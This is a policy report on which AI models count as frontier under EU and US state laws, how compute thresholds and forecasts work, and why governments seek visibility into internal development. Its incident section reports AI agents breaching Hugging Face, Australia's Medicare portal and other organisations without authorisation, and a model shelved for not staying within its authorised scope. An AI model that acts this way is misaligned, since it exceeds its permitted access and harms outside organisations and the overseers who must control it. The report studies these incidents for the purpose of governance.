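| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | Same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (D) | Unknown | Closed (D) | Verified organisations only (D) | Very likely (E) | Likely (E) | Yes (E) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | Level on Epoch's index (E) | Unknown | Closed (D) | Released (D) | Very likely (E) | Likely (E) | Yes (D) |
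| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, November) | Close behind (E) | Unknown | Closed (D) | Released (D) | Very likely (E) | Likely (E) | Yes (D) |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google, November) | Unknown | Unknown | Closed (D) | Released (D) | Likely (E) | Unknown | Yes (D) |
| Muse Ember (Meta, November) | Unknown; sold for repetitive tasks (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (D) |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI, August) | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (D) | Unknown | Closed (E) | Released (D) | Likely (E) | Likely (E) | Yes, with affiliates (E) |
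| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November) | Unknown | Unknown | Closed (D) | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (D) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, September) | 12 points behind in September (D) | Unknown | Open (D) | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (D) |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 13 points behind in September (E) | Unknown | Open (D) | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 14 points behind in September (E) | Unknown | Open (D) | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
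| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 19 points behind in September (E) | Unknown | Open (D) | Released (D) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, 2024; its latest on Epoch's list) | Far behind (E) | 2.1 × 10^25 (E) | Open (D) | Released (D) | Likely (E) | No (E) | Unknown |

The leading models fairly certainly fall in the EU's category, because a model at the top of the rankings meets the EU's capability test however its developer trained it. Training compute supports the same conclusion, since Epoch estimates that even GPT-4, from 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU threshold.

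The answers under the state laws are less certain. Only two models on Epoch's public list have compute estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Developers have had far more chips since those models appeared in 2025. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so newer models don't necessarily use more.

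Sometimes a company clearly qualifies even when it is unclear whether its newest model does. If the Grok-3 estimate is even roughly right, xAI is a frontier developer under California law, however much compute it used to train Grok 4.6. xAI is also in the same corporate group as SpaceX, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

### Why the compute column is nearly empty

In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. On 24 November 2026, its list had 33 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Epoch considers its compute estimates for nine of them high-precision. It has no estimate for another eight, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but included them because of their performance and the number of chips their developers had.

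When a developer gives no details, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. Epoch tested this method by hiding known figures and estimating them, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

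Epoch doesn't use this method, the main one available to outsiders, for reasoning models, because the extra computing power they use at inference raises their scores. That rules it out for the models that matter most, including Fable 5.2, since customers can't turn its reasoning off, and most of its rivals.

In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "Likely" if it should be correct within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. If a "Likely" estimate is 5 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, to 5 × 10^26, well above the American one.

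OpenAI has released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time, Zvi reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the figures provide some evidence of the scale and quality of pre-training. They don't show how much reinforcement learning came afterwards, and outsiders would still have to guess how efficient OpenAI's methods are.

### What companies have conceded

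Companies have settled some of these questions through what they signed or published. When the EU opened its code of practice for general-purpose AI for signature in the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, so xAI's signature strongly implies that it had one. A signature on the whole code is weaker evidence of having such a model, because small companies without one signed it too. None of the Chinese companies in the table was among the first signatories.

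A company's notification to the EU's AI Office would be much better evidence, but companies don't have to publish these notifications. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Finding a model on that list would be enough to fill in the EU column, but not the compute column.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for California's SB 53. The law requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so by presenting the document as compliance, Anthropic accepted that it had passed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. This doesn't show which of its models passed the compute threshold. Companies that join the Frontier Model Forum also accept that their models are frontier models, in the relative sense, because the Forum admits only companies that have them. OpenAI went further by classifying GPT-6 Astra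 at its own Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Hard cases

#### Cheaper versions

OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's standard token prices. If the claim is true, Sol probably belongs at the frontier in the relative sense. Whether it counts under a compute rule depends on how OpenAI made it, which can't be inferred from the low price. If Sol came out of Astra's pre-training run, the Commission would treat the two as one model. If OpenAI trained a separate small network on Astra's outputs, Astra's training compute wouldn't count, and Sol could be below the threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI's earlier small models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25.

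Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains. The EU and the US states should therefore treat them as one model, but South Korea regulates systems and could treat them as two.

#### Restricted and unreleased models

In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. OpenAI now limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Limiting access is a safeguard, but it doesn't change how capable a model is or how much compute its developer used. The EU's exclusion for models still in research probably doesn't cover either model, since customers were using both.

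The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. California's law would cover the model, released or not, if its training used more than 10^26 operations. EU rules normally don't cover a model that never reaches the market, but if this one came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, it may count as a version of a model already on the market. No public ranking includes it, so the top-ranked model may not be the most capable one in existence.

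#### Open-weight models

If the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, they trail by roughly 5 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of progress. A law that covers only models within a narrow margin of the best would then leave out most or all open-weight models.

Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack recent versions of Firefox in an offline test environment. Software companies often publish security fixes before they reach every user, and the model used such fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws they fixed. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, with no human help. Its web pages could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened them in those versions. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome.

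There is a strong case for counting GLM-5.3 as frontier AI if the term is defined by danger, even though the model was 13 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in September and the White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

#### Specialised scientific models

Epoch looked for models in biology, audio and game-playing trained with at least 10^25 operations and found none, so a rule based on compute can miss models that design proteins. It included three video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, because they outperformed a Meta video model that used slightly less than that amount. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover these video models, since they may not count as general-purpose AI.

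General models are also starting to do specialist work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells that can carry gene therapies into the body. A regulator worried about biological risks would need to test the leading general models as well as the small specialist ones.

#### Agents built on another company's model

According to *Models & labs*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, the coding-agent company Cognition trained its SWE-2.1 model by reinforcement learning on an open-weight base from Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. If the base used the same amount, EU rules would treat Cognition as the provider of a new model once it had used about another 10^24 operations, but the total would still be far below the threshold for systemic risk. If the base used more, both the amount Cognition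 would have to add and the total would be higher.

Most companies that sell agents do no training and only add tools and instructions to somebody else's model, so the Commission's one-third guideline would never apply to them. Kumar and Manning mention research suggesting that adding such software could count as modifying a model. If it does, the EU would have many more providers to supervise than any count of training runs suggests.

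### How fast the list grows

No model had reached 10^25 operations before 2023. Epoch's data show four by the end of that year, 24 by the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. Epoch thinks another 22 were below the threshold but can't rule them out. The true number in mid-2025 was therefore probably between 33 and 55, excluding any unannounced models.

The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released in 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, twelve of them between 7 October and 18 November. Adding 44 to 33 would overcount, because some of the 44 are small and several may share one pre-training run. The sum would also leave out every other company and the second half of 2025. Only forecasts are available for late 2026.

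Kumar and Manning start with the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini Ultra. Finally, they draw random model sizes in each range until they have used up that range's share of the compute, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

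Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the cost, chip speed and duration of the largest training run, then estimates how many other models will be released each year and how close they will come to the largest. Its middle scenario assumes that the most expensive cluster of chips costs $200 billion in 2030. The low and high scenarios assume $30 billion and $1 trillion.

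| Models released by | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not stated |
| End of 2029 | Not forecast | Not forecast | Over 200 (60–500) |

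The ranges for Kumar and Manning are 90% intervals, and Epoch's run from its low scenario to its high one.

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely on Epoch's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020–2023, and all the actual counts fell within their intervals, but they had built the method using data from those same years. I trust the direction of both forecasts much more than any single number in the table.

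Kumar and Manning give most weight to an estimate in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and the share in use grows 1.5-fold. Epoch has since found that quarterly additions to computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is close to the 2.25-fold figure. The high end of Epoch's own forecast looks doubtful because training that many models would take around 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely.

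Neither forecast is a count of models with legal duties. Some Chinese models will never go on sale in Europe, and the EU rules may not apply to models on the market before August 2025. The forecasts also leave out unreleased models, which California covers. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is based on V3, so a regulator that counted every version separately would have a longer list.

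### Fixed and moving thresholds

In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 48 new models will pass 10^25 operations in 2028. They also considered a threshold that would cover any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover only about 15 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan for that number much more easily.

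Such a threshold can rise suddenly, though. Before Grok-3 appeared in February 2025, the largest run with a figure on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below the threshold only because a competitor had released a larger model.

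Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the reference point for three months at a time, which would have kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the category. But the regulator would still need to know the size of the largest run. If Grok-3 used half of what Epoch estimates, the threshold should have been 2.3 × 10^25, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been above it with or without the three-month rule.

In its database, Epoch calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released. A model keeps that label after larger ones appear, so an old dangerous model stays in the category. But applying the rule requires knowing how much training compute other companies used, and the tenth-largest model may be no more dangerous than the eleventh.

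A moving threshold also exempts increasingly capable models. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that better methods get about 3.5 times as much from the same compute each year. A model just below the moving threshold would therefore have about 16 times as much effective compute as one in the same position a year earlier, compared with 3.5 times as much under a fixed threshold. To keep the capability at the threshold constant, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^25 after one year and 8 × 10^24 after two.

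A threshold that moves with the largest training run is therefore useful for finding new abilities, but for a known danger the threshold should fall over time, regardless of how many models that adds. A regulator concerned with both could require developers to submit a short notification for every model above a fixed threshold, and reserve its most detailed reviews for models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest. With the EU's 10^25 FLOP as the fixed threshold, the median forecasts for 2028 imply 48 new notifications and about 15 detailed reviews.

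## Why governments want to see how frontier AI is developed

The public knows little about how companies trained their newest models or what they keep in-house. Governments know somewhat more, partly through reporting laws and partly because some companies let official testers in early. People who think this isn't enough want more visibility, meaning that outsiders can learn what a company is developing, how, and with what results. Their argument has five premises:

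1. Developers know far more about their models than governments do.
2. A model can gain dangerous abilities during training that nobody planned.
3. A model can be involved in serious harm before its release.
4. Governments that lack information about development write rules that miss their target.
5. Enforcement and emergency response take time to prepare.

If all five are true, a government that waits for the finished product will often be too late.

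### What developers know

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from customers, researchers, journalists and rivals. They have no such sources for a model that stays inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments can't reliably tell which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's stated safety rules. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues wrote in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to share. Laws in the EU and several US states have since partly changed that.

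AI developers made little information public. Chayes and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing what happened once people used their models.

Even developers don't know everything their models can do. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. They also mention a user who, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, found a string of characters that made it malfunction. A government with full access to a company's files could therefore still miss the worst problem, because the company might not know about it.

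Chayes and colleagues use tobacco and oil to show what can happen when an industry keeps its research private. Tobacco manufacturers' research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Chayes and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives.

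The comparison is also limited because governments had independent evidence about smoking and climate change. Independent scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. The companies mainly cast doubt on this evidence. Independent scientists cannot study an unreleased AI model, which makes the case for visibility stronger.

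### Abilities that nobody planned

As developers add computing power, a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are, because some may come from how the tests are scored.

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see a leap, even if accuracy on single steps had improved steadily.

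This weakens the claim that dangerous abilities are unpredictable, but governments still need visibility. An attack with ten steps does damage only when all ten work, so the leap to completing all ten is what matters to the victim. If steady progress on single steps does give a warning, only the people testing the model during training can see it, and a government could get it only from them. Even they will miss some abilities, because a general model can do far more things than anyone has time to test.

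### Harm before release

Governments usually ask for safety tests before a product goes on sale. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars that might crash or toys that a child might choke on. These products pose little danger before they are sold. An AI model can do harm without ever going on sale, because the company's staff may use it, thieves may steal it, or it may gain access to other people's computers during testing.

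In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. Some models may never be meant for customers. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to develop intellectual property and sells that instead of the model.

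The public evidence about theft is less direct. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. This shows how fast weights spread once people outside the company have them, but it is little evidence of how hard they are to steal from a company that is guarding them, because Meta had shared them willingly.

Other laws already cover dangerous materials even when they are not for sale. In the United States, most people who possess certain pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government and accept inspections. The EU requires companies to register chemicals if they manufacture more than one tonne of them a year. McKernon and colleagues use both as models for an AI registry, but their own proposal requires registration only before public deployment, so a company that never released its best model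 would never have to register it.

### Rules written without information

A regulator that doesn't understand an industry may regulate the wrong companies, choose remedies that don't work, or cause unwanted side effects. Anderljung and colleagues make this point about regulation in general, and compute thresholds illustrate it in AI. OpenAI's staff presumably knew well before outsiders that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5. That information would have been useful to legislators who were then deciding whether to define frontier models by training compute.

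Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, predicted that if governments didn't build their own capacity to measure AI, new products would surprise policymakers and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. They also expected private companies to pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests.

The first prediction looks fairly accurate. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers wrote most of its rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so in this case the information was available and governments hadn't made enough use of it. Whittlestone and Clark addressed that problem by proposing that governments analyse published research and test products on the market. They expressly ruled out special access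 to companies' internal information. Their proposal would therefore reveal little about a model that only employees can use, so people worried about internal deployment have to ask for something more intrusive.

#### The evidence dilemma

Better information is slow to gather, and governments may have to act before they have it. Chayes and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the first international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may be unprepared when harm comes or too late to prevent it. Experts disagree about how urgent the choice is. In 2025, some thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months.

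Chayes and colleagues recommend that governments start with policies that produce evidence, an approach they call "trust but verify". Companies have most of the expertise, so they describe their own risks and safeguards, and outsiders then check their claims. Governments can use the results when they buy AI systems, write new rules, and decide which companies their few inspectors should look at first.

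California's SB 53 is an attempt to put this into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, says that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns, citing models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to databases without permission.

A reporting law is also an early measure based on limited evidence, but it is cheaper than a licensing system and easier to repeal if the danger turns out to be small. It only eases the dilemma, because someone must still decide how much evidence would justify stronger rules. A government that doesn't decide this in advance could collect reports for years and always find a reason to wait for more.

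### Time to prepare

Software emergencies can develop very fast. In 1988 a graduate student released a program he had written to count the computers connected to the internet. It copied itself out of control and, despite his efforts to stop it, compromised 5–10% of those computers within a day.

*The Closing Window* argues that governments need to track what AI models can do while companies are still building them, so that officials know when to restrain development before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a system before officials knew it existed.

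An early warning helps a government much more if it already has the legal powers and staff to act on it. OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's Critical level came 27 days before the release began. In that time, hospitals and power companies can fix some of their known weaknesses, and an agency can use its existing powers, but it can't write a new regulation or hire and train a technical team.

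### The incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from three companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The table shows when people learned of each case. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's incident report and from Fortune, and the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
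|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without being told by OpenAI | Unclear | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September | The same email | By 24 September |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
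| Google's test breach | May | By September | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September |

The Australian case has the best public record, because a senator's request led the government to release almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses these documents to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

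OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, and at least another 29 passed before the company sent the email. The email went to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) had reported the breach by 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

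OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old training and testing records after the Hugging Face attack. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also conceded that its initial responses "fell short".

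### What earlier visibility could have changed

If OpenAI had been required to report incidents within three days of discovering them, Australia would have heard about the breach by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did, and could have started work on the portal's weakness sooner. But this requirement would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. It would even give companies a reason not to review their agents' records, since they would only have to report incidents they discovered. To shorten that delay, a government would have to require companies to monitor what their agents do.

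If a government had known in May how OpenAI tested its agents, it might have prevented the breach. Officials could have asked why a model without the usual safeguards could reach public websites, and what would stop it from breaking into them. But they might also have missed the problem, since OpenAI's own engineers knew how they had set up the tests and didn't prevent the breach.

Anthropic's breaches began in April, Google's was in May, and OpenAI's agents reached the Medicare portal in June. If Anthropic had noticed its first breach at once and told a government, officials could have warned the other developers to check their test environments. Competitors have little reason to share embarrassing news with each other, so this is one of the stronger practical arguments for reporting to a common authority. The argument depends on Anthropic noticing in time, and the public record doesn't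 show when it did.

Government visibility into AI development would probably have done little once the attack on Hugging Face was under way. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until a week after it ended, so OpenAI couldn't have told a regulator before then. But if OpenAI had had better internal monitoring, Hugging Face might have learned sooner who was attacking it.

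The Australian government's delays were shorter than OpenAI's, but they would matter more in an emergency. If the message had been about an attack still in progress, leaving it unread for 36 hours could have allowed serious harm. A reporting law needs someone in government who reads the reports and knows whom to call.

These four cases are also the ones that somebody noticed and made public. They show that models can cause trouble before release, but not how often they do.

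### When AI speeds up AI research

The case for visibility becomes stronger if companies use their models to build better ones. Today, the public can roughly judge what models companies have from the ones they sell. That judgment becomes less accurate if research inside the companies speeds up while the time between finishing a model and releasing it stays the same.

If a company releases each model four months after it starts using it internally, its internal model is about 5 points ahead of its public one at the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI makes the company's research three times as fast, the same four-month delay puts the internal model 15 points ahead, a year of progress at today's pace. The company might also wait longer before releasing its best model, because the model would be worth more for doing research than as a product.

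People who worry about how frontier AI is developed have two main dangers in mind, both of which could arise without a company releasing anything. One is that a model with goals its developers didn't intend could influence the training of its successors, and staff who relied on it for most of their research might not notice. The other is that the company or a few of its leaders could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside knew enough to object.

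AI companies publish some measures of how much of their own research and development AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Help Net Security reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

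It is hard to tell from these figures how much faster research is going. A model could write 80% of the code and speed up the work very little if the slow part is choosing experiments or waiting for chips. Anthropic decides what counts as "leading" and used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI uses a different measure, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. Both companies also have reasons to exaggerate the speedup to investors and understate it to regulators.

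The results of an outside test were less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases and used a model that Anthropic has since replaced. A government trying to follow the trend would do better to ask how quickly each company's best internal model is improving and how far it is ahead of the public one, which only the companies can answer today.

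### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics of transparency rules argue that companies can publish a great deal without changing what they do. The first US warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The manufacturers had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. Chayes and colleagues accept that transparency is often not enough on its own, so they want someone independent to check companies' claims.

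Specific results that allow comparisons between companies seem to work better than general statements. Whittlestone and Clark describe Gender Shades, a 2018 project that tested face-analysis software from several companies and found that it worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its software, and the new version showed less bias. But the evidence came from outsiders who could test a product on the market, and a report by IBM about its own software might have had much less effect.

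The Medicare breach is more recent evidence that public exposure can change a company's behaviour. OpenAI announced its new notification policy after the breach became front-page news in Australia. The next incident will make it clearer whether OpenAI keeps to the policy.

### Who else might get the information

A government file on every frontier model would interest rival companies and foreign spies, and governments have sometimes failed to protect sensitive files. Chayes and colleagues mention hacks that exposed millions of US security clearances. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only what they clearly need, delete it on a schedule, and show it to only a few staff. Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of each item that a developer might disclose about its internal models, either publicly or in private reports to regulators.

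This objection is strongest against handing over model weights or training methods, which a thief could use directly. It is much weaker against reporting that a company has started a large training run or that a model has reached a certain danger level. Incident reports fall in between. A report on the Medicare portal would have helped attackers until Services Australia fixed the weakness but would have been fairly harmless afterwards, so a short period of secrecy would have been enough.

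The government might also misuse what it learns. Officials could use early knowledge of a model's cyber abilities to plan their own attacks, or they could pressure a company they dislike. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, whatever their merits, may have made other companies more nervous about telling officials that a model is dangerous.

Publishing more of the information would reduce this risk, because the government would have less that nobody else knew. Chayes and colleagues often prefer public disclosure anyway, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. But attackers can also read anything that is published. The best compromise is probably to publish a model's existence, its broad danger level and any resolved incidents, and to give technical details only to a body with some independence from the security services.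 No reporting rule can fully stop a government that is determined to abuse its access.

### Cost and free speech

Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen the leading companies. If reporting cost every developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 13% for a start-up that earns $15 million. The usual answer is to give smaller companies fewer duties, as the state laws do, or to ask mainly for information that developers already have, as McKernon and colleagues propose. Both approaches reduce the problem, but a small company with a dangerous model may then tell the government very little.

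In the United States, companies can also argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells than when it requires the business to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

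The date of an incident and the size of a training run look much closer to plain fact than a company's views on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. Requiring a company to publish those views is legally riskier, because experts disagree about the question and the answer is partly a matter of judgement. A drafter can lower that risk by asking instead for test results and descriptions of what the company does.

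### Harms from ordinary systems

Critics complain that frontier AI draws attention away from present harms, and this complaint applies as much to a government's inspectors as to its summits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to continuously monitor systems already in use, such as face-recognition software. In 2019 the US showed that large-scale testing of such systems is possible, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different groups of people.

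The institute could do this without seeing how the companies had developed their software, because it could test the finished systems. But outsiders can test a frontier model that is still inside a company only if the company or the law allows it. This is a good reason to have special access rules for frontier developers, but a government still has to decide how to divide its staff between frontier models and other software. Few people understand AI well enough to read a developer's safety report, and they are often the same people who could test the software used to decide welfare claims.

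## Deciding what developers must report, to whom and when

A reporting law has to specify who receives each piece of information and when. A regulator can use the size of a planned training run, for example, but the public can do very little with it. Almost everyone can use test results for a released model, including people who want to misuse the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The laws now in force require a lot of reporting when a model is released but, except for the EU's, little before then.

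### Planning and training

Before a training run starts, a regulator would want to know who is training the model, roughly how much compute the run will use, when it should end and what tests the developer plans along the way. The regulator could then have staff available at the right time. A security agency would mainly want to know where the weights will be kept and who is guarding them. If a company published these details, competitors would learn its schedule and thieves would learn when and where to look, so a short confidential notice makes more sense at this stage.

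The EU's two-week notice comes close to that. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations knows from the start that it will pass the EU threshold, so its notice is due at about the time training begins. A company with no plans to offer the model in Europe presumably doesn't have to give notice.

California does not require a company to tell the state that it has started a large training run. The full text of SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no such clause. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, so a newcomer's first framework might reveal that it has begun a large training run, but nothing visible changes when an established developer starts its next one.

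New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement must include the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. Officials can use these details to reach the company in an emergency, but the statement doesn't cover what the company is training.

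The US federal government briefly had a broader scheme. Executive Order 14110, from 2023, told companies to report their largest training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the requirement covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports covering the six months ahead. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule, and no mandatory federal scheme has replaced it.

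### Internal deployment

Once staff start using a model, a regulator needs to know what they use it for, which computers and accounts it can reach, how it did on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how far ahead of the public version it is. Most of this should stay confidential. A list of the systems an internal agent can reach would help an attacker, and information about the lead over the public version is valuable to rivals and investors. Outside researchers could still learn from totals, such as how many companies let a model work on its own successor.

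SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's published framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that risk. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

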